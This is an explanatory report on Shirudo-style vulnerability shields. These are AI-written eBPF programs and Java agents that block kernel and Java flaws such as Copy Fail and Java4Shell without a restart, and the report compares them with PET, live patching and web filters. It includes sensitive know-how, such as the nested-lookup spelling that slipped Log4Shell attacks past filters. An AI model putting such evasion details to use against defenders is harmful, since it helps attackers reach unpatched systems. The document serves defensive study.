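A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, which can run on different kinds of processor. Quarkslab's *how to write your first obfuscator of java bytecode* explains that the Java Virtual Machine, or JVM, then translates the bytecode into the host processor's instructions while the program runs. Java bytecode runs inside the application and is unrelated to eBPF bytecode, which the kernel runs.

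Most JVMs have a feature called Instrumentation that can change code they have already loaded. A developer used it to modify the game Minecraft, as described in xenondevs' *runtime patching in nova* (2023), and Amazon used the same approach against the Log4Shell flaw in 2021. Shirudo presumably uses it too. For a Base64 shield, it would work like this:

1. A program outside Elasticsearch asks its JVM to load a "Java agent". This is a small helper program that runs inside the JVM and has nothing to do with AI agents.
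2. The Java agent uses Instrumentation to get the bytecode of the class that contains the decoder. (A class is a unit of Java code.)
3. It adds the check and gives the changed class back to the JVM.
4. The JVM uses the new version the next time Elasticsearch calls the decoder. A call already in progress finishes with the old one.

The result might look like this in simplified form. This is an illustration, not the code Codex wrote.

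```
method decode(text):
    if the text is not valid Base64:     # the added check
        reject it with an error
    decode the text as before            # may use the faulty machine code
```

The faulty intrinsic is machine code, so changing Java bytecode doesn't repair it. Instead, the shield has to inspect the text before the decoder passes it to the intrinsic. As with the Copy Fail shield, the flaw remains, but the attack can't reach it.

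This shield should have fewer side effects than the one for Copy Fail, which refused every program that wasn't on a list. A correct Base64 check refuses only text that Java would have rejected anyway. But Java also has a more lenient decoder for email, which skips characters that don't belong to Base64. If the shield applied the strict rules to that decoder, it would refuse valid attachments.

### When does a Java shield load?

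By one account, Java upatches load when the Java process starts. That seems to conflict with the test, in which the team attached a shield to a process that was already running.

Java supports both methods. Dileo (2021), in *Tool Release*, notes that people often name Java agents in the command that starts an application, but another program can also attach one later. Shirudo would need both methods to protect Elasticsearch for long, because the added check exists only in the running process's memory and a restart loads the original decoder from disk. Shirudo could attach the shield to the running process, then load it again at each start until the owner installs the patch. The two accounts therefore probably describe the same shield at different times.

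If Shirudo could load Java shields only at startup, an owner would have to restart Elasticsearch to get one. Anyone who already had the patch could install it during that restart and wouldn't need the shield.

Attaching an agent after a JVM has started doesn't always work, because an administrator can start the JVM with this feature turned off. Dileo's tool is designed to force a JVM to accept an agent. A machine may also run several Java applications, each with its own copy of the decoder in memory, so Shirudo would have to add the check to every copy.

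### Who verifies a Java shield?

Ordinary software on the target verifies the signature on a Java upatch. The kernel can't verify it as it does for eBPF, because the kernel's checks run when an eBPF program is loaded, and a Java shield doesn't load one. In October, Fastabend and colleagues still defined an upatch entirely in terms of BPF programs, so support for Java may have been added later.

The kernel's verifier doesn't examine the Java code either. It rejects eBPF programs that might never end, but no similar check stops a Java shield from containing an endless loop. Such a shield could load normally and then hang the first request that reached it. Testing and human review therefore matter even more for Java shields.

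A Java shield may also be easier to remove. Shirudo's labels protect the upatch file, but the active check is in Elasticsearch's memory. A program running as root, or under the same user account as Elasticsearch, can normally attach its own Java agent and restore the original decoder. Shirudo would have to block such attachments separately. The launch test didn't involve an attacker who already had this access.

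### How much does one blocked attempt prove?

In the test, Codex wrote a working Java shield for a real flaw, and the team added it without stopping the application. This is useful because many companies run the affected software. But as Zorz notes, the people who built Shirudo also ran the test and chose its conditions.

Those conditions were fairly favourable. Java4Shell is in one well-defined place, and the rules for valid Base64 are public and precise. Calif's explanation and the patch had also been available for six days by the time of the announcement, although it isn't clear whether Codex used them. Many flaws have no such simple rule for telling a harmful request from a normal one. An agent that can write this shield might still struggle with a flaw that depends on the order of several valid requests.

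Elasticsearch was also one of the less urgent targets, because an attacker has to log in before using the flaw against it but can attack Jira or Jenkins without an account. A shield in Java's decoder should work for those applications too, since they use the same code. Repeating the test on several of them would be an easy way to check.

OpenAI mentions a single exploit attempt in its summary, and neither OpenAI nor Zorz reports a test with altered exploits. It isn't clear whether the shield would stop a variant, just as it isn't clear for a Copy Fail shield that passes one reproducer. Java programs can also reach the decoder through several methods, and a check in only one would leave the others open. A thorough test would therefore send different malformed texts through each method.

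Neither account gives a rate of false rejections. "Elasticsearch kept running" means the process didn't crash, but it could still have refused valid logins. A test for false rejections should include unusual but valid Base64, where a badly written check is most likely to fail.

The effect on speed is unknown too. OpenJDK's developers wrote the faulty machine code to make decoding faster, and a shield that examines every character first would lose some of that speed. The slowdown would hardly matter for a short password but might for a server that decodes large uploads all day. A test under heavy load would show whether the slowdown was acceptable there.

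The benefit of avoiding a restart also depends on how the owner runs Elasticsearch. Restarting a single server interrupts searches. Larger installations usually spread the work over several servers, so an administrator can patch and restart them one at a time while the others keep handling searches. For those owners, the shield would mainly be useful for protecting the servers until a fixed version was ready and tested.

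The result is weak evidence about how well shields work in the kernel. The Java check didn't need a kernel hook or have to pass the eBPF verifier, and those two requirements are among the main obstacles for a kernel shield.

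## How many vulnerabilities can shields stop?

The best evidence for the kernel is an experiment on 489 CVEs that Fastabend and colleagues presented in October. AI-written detectors worked for 317 of them (65%), but a detector only notices an attempt to trigger a flaw. Mitigations stop the attempt, and the developers had only 30 that were verified, about 6% of the 489.

### The experiment on 489 CVEs

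The developers scanned for high-severity, reproducible flaws from June to September 2026 and had a language model write a detector for each. A detector succeeded if it loaded, passed a health check and passed a test with the flaw's reproducer. To pass that test, it presumably had to raise an alarm when the reproducer triggered the flaw.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detector loaded and passed its tests | 317 | 64.8% |
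| A kernel module was missing | 89 | 18.2% |
| The verifier refused the program | 34 | 7.0% |
| The hook function was inlined or otherwise missing | 22 | 4.5% |
| The model could not identify the source code | 20 | 4.1% |
| The kernel refused to attach the program | 7 | 1.4% |

Missing modules caused more than half of the failures. Linux keeps many drivers and network features in modules that a machine loads only when it needs them, and a kprobe can't attach to a function that isn't in memory. A machine that never loads the module isn't exposed to the flaw either. But Linux loads some modules automatically when a program tries to use the feature, so an attacker may be able to get the faulty code loaded. If the owner doesn't use the feature, the simplest defence is to stop the module from loading instead of using a shield.

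In 34 cases the model couldn't produce a version the verifier would accept. In another 22, the function the program was meant to watch was missing from the running kernel, often because of inlining. The developers describe 20 more failures only as "source reference unknown", which probably means the model couldn't trace the CVE to particular code and so wrote no program. In the last seven, the program was acceptable but the kernel wouldn't attach it at the chosen place. Kernel developers don't allow kprobes on some functions, for example because the kprobe system uses them itself and could end up calling itself forever.

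Excluding the 89 missing modules, the success rate is 317 out of 400, or 79%. This is a fairer measure of how well the model writes detectors, but if those modules had been present, the rate for the whole set could have been from 65%, if none of the extra detectors worked, to 83%, if all of them did.

The 489 are also a selected group. At about 33 kernel CVEs a day, four months would bring roughly 4,000, so the experiment covered around an eighth of them. Limiting it to severe flaws makes sense because those are the ones an operator would want to block. Requiring a reproducer may have made the set easier. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested AI agents on 100 flaws from KernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits. The agents, which could browse the code, run virtual machines and use a debugger, reproduced somewhat more than half. Newer models probably do better, but the flaws they still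 can't reproduce are likely to include many that depend on rare timing, which are also hard to detect.

The developers don't report how often the detectors raised false alarms. A detector that reacted every time a program used the faulty function would pass the reproducer test, but it would be of little use on a busy server.

### Why are there only 30 mitigations?

The developers had finished and verified 30 mitigations by October. They call it "an open question" how many of the 317 detectors can become mitigations, and they don't say how many they tried to convert. Their success rate would be 75% if they tried 40, but under 10% if they tried all 317. We therefore can't infer from this count the most that shields could achieve, and it would be a mistake to report that Shirudo "can stop 6% of kernel flaws".

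The final number will probably be well below 317, though. A mitigation needs an LSM hook or a function marked as safe to fail, and many device drivers and parts of the networking code have neither, according to Anton Protopopov's *Scaling BPF LSM hooks and error injection across the kernel* (2026).

Suppose a driver copies data from a program without checking its length. A detector attached to the copying function can check whether the length is too large. If the driver has no hook there, the nearest place to refuse may be the LSM hook that the kernel calls when a program opens the device. The program hasn't sent any data at that point, so there is no length to check. The shield can only block the program from opening the device or let the attack through.

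The developers probably mean this when they say that a mitigation "often requires widening scope", with "increasingly more aggressive side effects", as with Copy Fail. Some of the 30 may therefore be blocks that many operators would not use.

A detector can also kill the program that triggered the flaw. eBPF has had a function for this since Linux 5.3. But the kernel ends the program only when the program is about to return from the kernel to its own code, and by then the faulty write has usually happened. Killing the program can still stop an exploit that needs several more steps, but it doesn't help if the first write crashes the machine.

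Mistakes also do more harm in a mitigation than in a detector. If a detector wrongly identifies an ordinary request as an attack, somebody has to check an alert, but a mitigation would block the customer's request.

### PET and the problem of stopping halfway

Before Shirudo, researchers had shown that eBPF could block a wide range of kernel flaws, but they changed the kernel to do it. *PET* (Wang, Chen and Zeng, 2023) describes a system that writes the blocking program automatically, without AI, from a sanitizer's report. A sanitizer is a testing tool, built into a special, slow version of the kernel, that detects bad memory accesses.

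One of their examples is CVE-2016-6187, in the security module AppArmor. The faulty code writes a zero at the end of some text, and if the text fills its buffer completely, the zero lands one byte too far. PET handles it like this:

1. It reads the sanitizer's report to find the type of error and the instruction that caused it, 278 bytes into the function.
2. It uses the compiler's debugging information to find the same instruction in the ordinary kernel, where it is only 143 bytes in.
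3. It fills in a ready-made eBPF program with that position and a condition for the error.
4. The program runs just before each write and tests the condition. If the write is safe, the kernel carries on.
5. If the write is unsafe, the program records the attempt, kills the process responsible, skips the write and sends the kernel to the end of the function with an error code.

The condition for a safe write is

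start ≤ address < start + length

If a 64-byte buffer starts at address 1000, the last valid address is 1063. A write to 1064 fails the test.

The fifth step is the difficult one, because by the time the kernel reaches the bad write, it may have taken a lock or reserved memory that it would normally release later in the function. PET adds more programs that track these operations and undo them as the kernel leaves the function. The researchers have to list in advance which operations come in pairs, such as locking and unlocking. If they miss a pair, the kernel could fail to release a lock, and other programs could wait for it forever.

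Wang and colleagues collected 34 flaws. Three were data races without public exploits or test programs, which they used only to measure speed. PET blocked the other 31. They then ran every exploit 100 times and used the machine for ordinary work for more than three months without trouble. To check for false alarms, they spent about 150 hours altering the exploits to reach the faulty code without triggering the flaw, and PET raised none with its default settings. An earlier system, described in *Undo Workarounds for Kernel Bugs* by Seyed Talebi, Yao and colleagues, did worse on this test. Wang and colleagues say this is because it undid operations even when nothing had gone wrong. The earlier system also required rebuilding the kernel.

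PET slowed the machine by less than 3% on average for every flaw but one. The exception was in a function that handles incoming network packets, where the average slowdown was 4.3% and some network tests ran more than 10% slower. The slowdown grew steadily as the researchers added programs, reaching about 10% on most tests with all 34 loaded, so operators have a reason to load only the shields a machine needs.

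PET's 31 out of 31 and Shirudo's 30 out of 489 aren't directly comparable, because PET's programs could do more. Wang and colleagues added functions to the kernel that let an eBPF program change the processor's registers, and so jump over an instruction. The standard kernel doesn't allow this, and the recent additions that Fastabend and colleagues list don't include it. They do plan wider use of fmod_ret, which would let a shield skip a whole function. PET shows that many flaws have a simple enough condition to block, but it doesn't show that a shield can block them on a kernel whose developers are unwilling to give eBPF that much control.

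### PET's successors and RapidPatch

*VulShield* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to PET, puts its checks in a kernel module instead of using eBPF. This lets it work on older kernels and protect applications as well. VulShield handles nine types of flaw, compared with PET's five, and stopped every case the researchers tried. But the eBPF verifier doesn't examine kernel modules, so a mistake in VulShield could crash the machine. VulShield reduces this risk by using one module for all flaws and giving it only a fixed set of actions.

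*RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) solves a somewhat different problem. It brought eBPF to small embedded devices, such as industrial controllers, which run simple real-time systems instead of Linux. The developers of such a system write one eBPF patch, and the makers of different devices adapt it to their own software. According to *AutoPatch* (2024), RapidPatch adds a branch instruction at the start of each function so that the device can run a patch there later. This gives it a hook wherever it needs one. But it relies on an official patch, so it only helps when a patch exists and the device doesn't have it yet.

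| Project | Where it runs | Flaws blocked | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RapidPatch (2022) | Embedded devices prepared in advance | Over 90% of those tested | Under 0.6% |
| PET (2023) | Linux with added eBPF functions | 31 of 31 | Usually under 3% per flaw |
| VulShield (2025) | Linux kernel and applications, through a module | All those tested, of nine types | At most 1.047% |
| Shirudo (October 2026) | Linux, through eBPF | 30 so far, from a set of 489 | Not reported |

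The percentages aren't directly comparable because each team chose its own flaws and tests. Later work on embedded devices has mostly tried to reduce the overhead of RapidPatch's method or extend it to more hardware. AutoPatch drops the eBPF virtual machine, which uses too much time and memory for some real-time devices. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) deals with the many processor types in embedded devices. In *Kintsugi*, Mackensen, Niesler and colleagues (2025) report negligible overhead for their method.

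### Which kinds of flaw suit a shield?

Shields are best suited to flaws caused by a missing check, because the shield can supply it. The Java4Shell shield did this for malformed text. Li and colleagues cite research that found about 70% of patches for memory corruption rely on logical conditions of this kind.

Even a simple check can be incomplete. CVE-2021-42008 was in the kernel's driver for 6pack, an amateur radio protocol, for 16 years. The faulty function writes three bytes in a row without checking that the buffer has room. A sanitizer's report may identify only one of the three writes, so Li and colleagues argue that PET would probably guard only that one. A shield author who reads the function can see that checking for three free bytes before the first write covers them all. An AI agent that understands the code could therefore do better here than a fixed template. It would still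 need a hook that can block the operation, and this function is deep inside a driver.

Few servers have any use for amateur radio, so an operator could block the driver. A flaw in a rarely used feature is easiest to stop on an ordinary kernel, because the shield's author doesn't need to describe the flaw precisely. In May 2026, Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable kernels, proposed a general tool for this called killswitch. An administrator names a function and a return value, and until the next reboot the kernel returns that value instead of running the function. In the proposal, which Moore (2026) quotes in *[PATCH] killswitch*, Levin wrote that often "the simplest mitigation is to stop calling the buggy function".

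Other kernel developers worried about the consequences of choosing the wrong function. One of them, quoted in a reply by Levin (2026), warned of "worse bugs than the one being mitigated". An administrator could disable a security check by making it always return "allowed". Levin answered that live patching carries similar risks, and that a list of approved functions would take the decision away from the user. Protopopov agrees that killswitch solves the problem of missing hooks, but wants a longer approved list because he doesn't think killswitch can be kept under control. The number of kernel flaws Shirudo can stop depends partly on the outcome of this debate.

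Memory-lifetime errors are harder to shield against, and attackers use them often. In a use-after-free, the kernel frees a piece of memory but keeps its address and later uses it. By then, an attacker may have filled that memory with their own data. Wang and colleagues collected 244 public kernel exploits and write-ups from the previous decade and found that 37.3% relied on this kind of flaw. Accesses outside a buffer came second, at 26.3%.

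A shield against a use-after-free has to connect two events that may be far apart. For CVE-2022-2586, in the kernel's firewall code, PET puts one program where the kernel frees the memory and another where it uses the old address. The first skips the freeing, so an attacker can't get hold of the memory, and adds the address to a list. The second stops any use of an address on the list. PET then has to find out when it can safely release the memory, or an attacker could fill the machine's memory by triggering the first step repeatedly. To do this, it searches for leftover copies of the address. The slower of its two modes checks 256 MB every eight seconds, so a full search of a machine with 16 GB takes eight and a half minutes. The list alone can take up 915 MB.

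Shirudo could use the same two positions to detect the attack, but on an ordinary kernel it couldn't skip the freeing. The practical alternative is again a wider block. An ordinary user normally needs a user namespace to reach this firewall code, so a program like Cloudflare's, which restricts user namespaces, would stop many such attacks but also break some harmless software.

A related error is reading memory before the kernel has filled it in, which can reveal old secrets. Here even detection is uncertain. PET saves the memory's contents at the start and compares them when the kernel reads it. In one case the memory is 96 bytes long. If PET raises an alarm only when all 96 bytes are unchanged, it misses an error that leaves just a few of them unfilled. If it raises one when any byte is unchanged, it reacts to bytes that happened to hold the right value already. With random old contents,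 the chance of at least one such match is

1 − (255/256)^96 ≈ 0.31

So nearly a third of harmless reads would set it off. Wang and colleagues made the first rule the default.

In a race, the result depends on which of two processors gets to the same memory first. One example is CVE-2017-2636, in a driver for a type of serial connection. PET runs a program before and after each of the two accesses. The first program in each pair leaves a marker in a shared table and the second removes it, so if a program finds a marker already there, the other processor is in the middle of its access. PET blocked the exploit, but by default it only reports such races, because many are harmless. With a simpler shield that checks a value, another processor can change the value after the check but before the kernel uses it. Few machines need the serial driver, so most owners would have done better to block it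 outright.

Logic flaws are probably the worst fit for a narrow shield, because every step can look normal. In Dirty Frag, the kernel wrote to memory that was in use and within its limits. The write was wrong only because the same memory held a copy of a protected file. To recognise this, a shield would have to know how the memory had reached the networking code, which another part of the kernel had decided earlier. The official fix marked shared memory so that the IPsec code would avoid it. Antiy's *Fragment Amnesia* (2026) traces the next flaw, Fragnesia, to that fix. If the kernel's developers could get the rule wrong with full access to the code, an agent writing a shield overnight could too.

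## How does Shirudo compare with kernel live patching and virtual patching?

Live patching and virtual patching could protect running Linux systems without a restart long before Shirudo. Live patching replaces faulty kernel functions with corrected ones while the kernel runs. Virtual patching leaves the vulnerable program unchanged and blocks attacks before they reach it. A Shirudo shield runs inside the kernel or the application, as a live patch does, but it usually blocks attacks, as a virtual patch does, instead of correcting the code.

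Kernel live patching and virtual patching save time at different points. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a post from Google's security research team Project Zero, divides patching into stages that end with delivery and activation. Live patching removes only activation, which sometimes means a restart, so somebody still has to write, test and deliver the fix. A virtual patch or a shield can be ready before any fix exists because it doesn't need to contain one.

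### Building and loading a live patch

A live patch starts from the official patch. With Red Hat's kpatch tools, the vendor compiles the kernel with and without that patch, compares the results, and finds every function whose machine code changed. The tools put the new versions of those functions into a kernel module, which the customer's machine loads much like a driver.

Inlining causes more trouble for shields than for live patches. Suppose the compiler has copied a short faulty function into five larger ones. The fix changes all five, so the live patch replaces them all, but a shield may have no function left to attach to.

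To redirect calls to the new version, live patching uses ftrace, the kernel's tool for tracing which functions run. The compiler leaves a place at the start of most kernel functions where ftrace can insert a call to other code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch*, the redirection has to happen before the function changes its inputs or the stack, which is the memory where a task keeps track of the functions it is in the middle of. (A task is a running program or one of its threads.) The new function can then start exactly as the old one would have. In simplified form:

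```
at the start of the old function:
    if the current task has switched to the live patch:
        run the new function instead
    otherwise:
        carry on with the old function
```

In the shop example, the new function would contain the check that the maintainers added, so it would stop every exploit that depends on the missing check, including those nobody has thought of yet. A shield stops only attacks that pass through its hook and meet its condition.

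But, like VulShield's module, a live patch doesn't go through the eBPF verifier, so a badly made one can crash the machine. The *Patch Author Guide* for kpatch (2015) warns that a successful build doesn't mean a patch is safe to apply. It also says that a human kernel expert should analyse each patch, and that there is "no substitute for human analysis". That is a stricter standard than taking a few minutes to approve an AI agent's shield. A live patch also has the advantage that the kernel's maintainers have already reviewed the fix it contains.

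### Switching one task at a time

The test in the pseudocode matters when a patch changes several functions that depend on each other. Suppose one function locks some data, another unlocks it, and the patch makes both use lock B instead of lock A. A task that ran the old version of the first function and the new version of the second would take A but release B, so any other task that needed A would wait forever.

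To prevent this, the kernel switches each task to all the new functions at once, when the task isn't in the middle of any old one. Kernel developers call the rules for this the consistency model. For a sleeping task, the kernel reads the stack and switches the task if none of the affected functions are on it. This usually switches most tasks on the first try. A busy task switches when it returns from the kernel to its own code, for instance after the kernel opens a file for it. A task that starts during the changeover begins with the same functions, old or new, as the task that started it.

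The changeover usually takes a few seconds, but a single task can hold it up by sleeping inside an affected function. The kernel tries to wake such tasks with a fake signal every 15 seconds. If a task stays stuck, the administrator can cancel the live patch or force the switch. Forcing it risks the kind of mix-up described above and means the module can never be removed. The documentation advises planning a reboot after a forced switch and applying no more live patches until then.

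A simple shield avoids this problem because it checks each request separately and doesn't change the kernel's functions. A shield that has to track earlier requests has a milder version of the problem, because it has no record of requests made before it was loaded.

### From Ksplice to livepatch

Jeff Arnold introduced Ksplice, the first well-known live patching system for Linux, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2008. Ksplice stopped all the processors for less than a millisecond, checked that no task was using the functions it wanted to replace, and inserted jumps to the new ones. Arnold and Frans Kaashoek tested it on 64 kernel security patches from 2005 to 2008, and it could apply 56 with no extra code. The other eight changed the kernel's data as well as its functions, and needed about 17 lines of extra code on average.

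Oracle bought the company behind Ksplice in 2011 and made the service part of its paid Linux support. Red Hat and SUSE, another Linux vendor, released their own systems in 2014. Red Hat's kpatch briefly stopped the machine to check every task's stack, as Ksplice did. SUSE's kGraft switched each task separately as it left the kernel, which avoided the pause but could take much longer if a task stayed in the kernel.

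In 2015, kernel developers added livepatch, a shared foundation for kpatch and kGraft, to Linux 4.0. It could redirect functions but had no consistency model, so it was suitable only for simple patches. In 2017, Linux 4.12 added the present model, which combines kGraft's per-task switching with kpatch's stack checks. Red Hat now uses kpatch mainly to build livepatch modules.

### Why changes to data are hard

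Live patching replaces the kernel's functions but leaves its existing data in place. Suppose the kernel keeps a 48-byte record for each connected device, and a patch adds an 8-byte field to the end. One record occupies addresses 2000 to 2047, and the next starts at 2048. A patched function would write the first record's new field at 2048, so the live patch would introduce a memory error by overwriting the start of the second record.

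Developers writing a live patch therefore have to rework any patch that changes data. Sometimes changing the code that reads the data is enough. In an example from the kpatch guide, a patch adds an entry to a table of functions that handle events in virtual machines. Only one function reads the table, so the developer can add a check for the new event to that function instead of changing the table.

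If a fix changes a single stored value, the live patch can make the change with a small routine that runs at load time. The fix for CVE-2016-5696, a flaw in the kernel's network code, raised a limit from 100 to 1,000. In the guide's version, the routine raises the limit only if it is still 100, so it doesn't overwrite a different value set by an administrator. A second routine restores the old limit when somebody removes the live patch.

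Adding a field to a record takes more work. A live patch can keep the new data in shadow variables, which the kernel stores separately from the original record. The Linux kernel documentation's *Shadow Variables* describes a table in which the kernel looks up this data by the record's address and an identifying number. In one example, the official fix for a race in the Wi-Fi code added a lock to the record of each connected device. The live patch instead creates a separate lock for each new record, and the patched functions look it up.

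Devices that connected before the live patch have no such lock. In the guide's version, the code runs without one, so those devices stay unprotected until they reconnect. The kernel documentation also shows a version that creates the missing lock the first time the code needs it. Both versions are longer than the official fix and contain code that its developers never wrote or tested, so they need their own review.

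Live patches also can't easily correct the effects of code that has already run. If a routine sets up a device incorrectly at startup, replacing the routine later doesn't fix the device's setup. The patch author may be able to repair it with another routine, but according to the guide, some changes to hardware setup can't be live patched at all.

### What live patching services cover

Few companies build their own live patches. Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, include them in their paid support, and TuxCare sells KernelCare, a live patching service for several distributions. The distributions' own services generally cover only the more serious flaws. They also support each kernel for a limited time, typically between six months and a little over a year, after which the customer has to restart into a newer one. A company that now restarts every month could therefore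 restart only once or twice a year.

A live patch also has to match the exact kernel build, so a provider would need a separate one for each of Ubuntu's many kernel packages and each older build that customers still run. A single shield can often fit many builds. A company that compiles its own kernels, such as Cloudflare, can't use a distribution's live patches and would have to build its own.

Applications have had less support for live patching. SUSE has a system for live patching shared libraries, and SUSE's *Creating a User Space Live Patch* (2026) explains how to make a patch. But according to the system's Debian manual page, each library must be rebuilt with room for redirected calls, and the program must have loaded a helper library when it started. A company that hasn't made these preparations has to restart the program before it can use live patches, so it might as well install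 the ordinary patch.

### Filtering attacks before they arrive

Virtual patching usually happens on the network. A web application firewall, or WAF, sits between the internet and a web application and checks each request before passing it on. An intrusion prevention system does a similar job for other kinds of traffic. A security team or the filter's vendor blocks attacks on a new flaw by writing a rule that matches them, for example by looking for certain text in a certain field. The team can first run the rule in a mode that only logs matches, much like a shield's monitoring mode.

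One filter can protect hundreds of applications, whatever language or kernel they use, whereas a shield has to run on every machine it protects. Filters also don't require the owner to have access to the vulnerable machine, which helps with closed appliances.

A rule can be crude. In October 2026, Calif, the firm that also found Java4Shell, published two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. The fixes were in PHP's source code, but distributions had not yet packaged them. *Security Through Binary Patching* (pancake, 2026) lists some quick defences, including rewriting certain headers in the proxy that receives the requests, or refusing all data in the "multipart" format, which would also stop file uploads from browsers. The post then describes a different method, changing a few bytes of the compiled PHP program by hand.

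Log4Shell, a flaw that became public on 9 December 2021, showed how quickly filters can be deployed and how easily attackers can get around them. The flaw was in Log4j, a library that many Java applications use to write logs. Log4j treated text of the form `${...}` as an instruction and replaced it with the result. An instruction beginning `${jndi:` could make the application contact a server chosen by the attacker and run code from it. The attacker only had to put the instruction in text that the application would log, such as the name of a visitor's browser or, on Minecraft servers, a chat message.

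By 10 December, Cloudflare had added rules against the attack to its web filter, which protected its customers without any change to their servers. The most obvious rule is to refuse requests that contain `${jndi:`. Attackers soon avoided such rules by writing, for example, `${${lower:J}ndi:`. This is how the disguise works:

1. The filter searches the request for `${jndi:`, doesn't find it, and lets the request through.
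2. The application passes the text to Log4j.
3. Log4j deals with the inner instruction first. It means "make J lower-case", so the result is "j".
4. The text now begins `${jndi:`, and Log4j carries out the attacker's instruction.

If an attacker can write each letter plainly or in one of three disguised forms, the four letters of "jndi" have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 spellings. Disguises can also be nested inside one another, so a filter can't check against a complete list. Vendors added broader rules, but a rule that blocks anything containing `${` would also stop a programmer from posting harmless code that contains it.

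The filter had difficulty because it checked the text before Log4j had processed it. A program inside the application can intervene later, at the lookup code that every spelling of the attack ends up calling. Disabling that code blocks every version, and Amazon's hot patch for Log4Shell did this in 2021. A program inside the application also protects against text that never passes through the filter, such as a message from another server on the company's own network.

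The first corrected version of Log4j also left some routes open to attackers, and its developers released another within days. A filter that stopped most attacks was still useful to owners who had to update twice.

### Stopgaps on the machine itself

Linux has two simpler ways to block an attack locally. One is seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the kernel. A seccomp filter can check the numbers in a request but can't follow a memory address to read the data stored there, so it can't tell which file a program wants to open. It could block Copy Fail, because that attack needs an AF_ALG socket, which a program requests by number. A filter normally has to be in place when the program starts, so an administrator who adds a rule to a service's settings must restart the service, though not the machine.

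The other is to stop the kernel from loading the module that contains the flaw. This takes only a couple of commands and blocks every route to the module's code, including any that a shield's author might miss, but it also takes the feature away from everyone.

Some kernels have the faulty code built in, so there is no module to block. For Copy Fail on Red Hat systems, SolusVM, which makes virtual server management software, gave instructions to add a boot option that disables the code and then reboot. A shield has a clear advantage here, because a stopgap that needs a restart saves no time once the real patch is available.

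### Does Shirudo replace faulty code?

Shirudo's makers describe it partly as live patching. Fastabend and colleagues call it "BPF live-patching infra" in the title of their October talk, and Isovalent says a mitigation can "replace the vulnerable code with fixed code". If the released version could do this in the kernel, it would compete directly with livepatch.

Shirudo doesn't appear to replace faulty kernel functions with corrected ones, as kernel live patching does. Bisi, who worked from the official documentation and Isovalent's training lab, describes two kinds of upatch, and neither does this. One is an eBPF program that attaches to a kernel hook or to the start or end of a function, and the other is a Java agent. The nearest eBPF equivalent to replacing a function, fmod_ret, only makes the function fail rather than correcting it.

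Isovalent's claim does hold for Java. Linuxiac reports that the Java4Shell shield modified the running decoder. A Java agent can replace the whole body of a method, so a shield could contain the official fix for a bug in ordinary Java code. The Java4Shell shield couldn't contain the official fix because that bug was in machine code.

The developers seem to use "live patching" loosely, as others in the field do. InfoQ, for example, applies the term to eBPF programs that intercept a harmful operation before the kernel carries it out. Borkmann and Fastabend use the term "live mitigations" in the abstract for the October talk, which is more accurate for the kernel.

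Bisi compares Shirudo to a web application firewall for the kernel but warns against taking the comparison too far, since Shirudo doesn't filter web requests at the edge of a network. Like a firewall, a shield can miss an attack variant that its author didn't expect. But a shield has more information because it runs in the kernel and can inspect the operation a program requests, while a network filter has to predict what the program will do with a web request.

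### Copy Fail by each method

Copy Fail became public on 29 April 2026, and a working exploit was available within 24 hours, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The defences arrived over the next few days:

| Date | Method | What was available |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Module blocking | An Ubuntu update that disabled the faulty module |
| 30 April | eBPF program | Cloudflare's own program, across its fleet |
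| 1 May | Full patch | Corrected kernels for AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10 |
| 2 May | Live patch | KernelCare patches for most major distributions |

Blocking the module was the fastest option. Ubuntu sent out the block as an ordinary package update on the day of the disclosure, according to *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026). Most programs that used the module were expected to switch to their own encryption code, but Stanescu warned that some might not be able to. Programs already running might need a restart before they switched. Ubuntu planned to withdraw the block once its corrected kernels were available.

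Linux distributions released the full patch at different times. On 30 April, CERT-EU (2026), which handles computer security for the European Union's institutions, listed no fix for Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023 or SUSE's enterprise version. AlmaLinux (2026) first asked volunteers to test its corrected kernels, then released them to everyone by 1 May. Each machine still had to reboot to start using the corrected kernel.

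The live patch did not arrive much sooner. Telecu's *How to protect your Linux server from CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* lists K20260430_07 as the first KernelCare patch level that covers the flaw, which suggests that work on it had begun by 30 April. The change log in Yourwebhoster's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) dates its general release for most major distributions to 2 May. An AlmaLinux administrator willing to reboot could therefore have had the full patch first. The live patch was valuable because it corrected the code without a reboot.

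A web filter could not stop Copy Fail itself, because the attack consists of requests from a program to the kernel on the same machine and doesn't require network traffic. If the attacker first had to break into a web application to run that program, a filter might stop the break-in, but only if it had a rule for the application's flaw.

A shield could stop the attack as Cloudflare's eBPF program did, without blocking a module that the company needed. Arges and colleagues also show that Cloudflare combined methods. On the afternoon of 30 April, it decided to roll out the patched kernel through its normal reboots and rely on the eBPF program in the meantime. The program made it unnecessary to speed up the move to a newer kernel series instead.

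A reboot also clears any file that an attacker has altered in memory, while a live patch or a shield leaves it there. An administrator who uses either one after an exploit has started circulating should check for tampering, because an attacker who gained root may have left something behind that would survive even a reboot.

### Java4Shell by each method

Java4Shell is in the Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs, so kernel live patching can't correct it. SUSE's live patching system for libraries probably wouldn't help either, even on a machine prepared for it. The runtime writes the faulty machine code into memory as it starts, so the code isn't an ordinary library function. The full patch requires restarting each Java application.

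A network filter could help. If a company runs Jira, for example, its filter could reject requests with malformed Base64 text in the login header. The rules for valid Base64 are precise, so the attacker can't reword the attack as freely as with Log4Shell. The filter could cover every Java application behind it within hours.

But the filter works only if it checks the data that carries the attack. An application may decode Base64 from a file upload or a stored message, or only after unpacking other data that the filter can't read. A filter that checks only incoming requests would also miss an attack from a malicious server that a Java program connects to.

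A shield in the decoder can check the text just before the faulty code processes it, wherever the text came from, which is an advantage over the filter. The test with Elasticsearch suggests that this can work in practice, but the shield has to be applied to every Java process on every machine. Seccomp could not stop the faulty write, because decoding text inside a program involves no request to the kernel. A seccomp filter already in place might still limit what the attacker could do next, for example by preventing the application from starting other programs.

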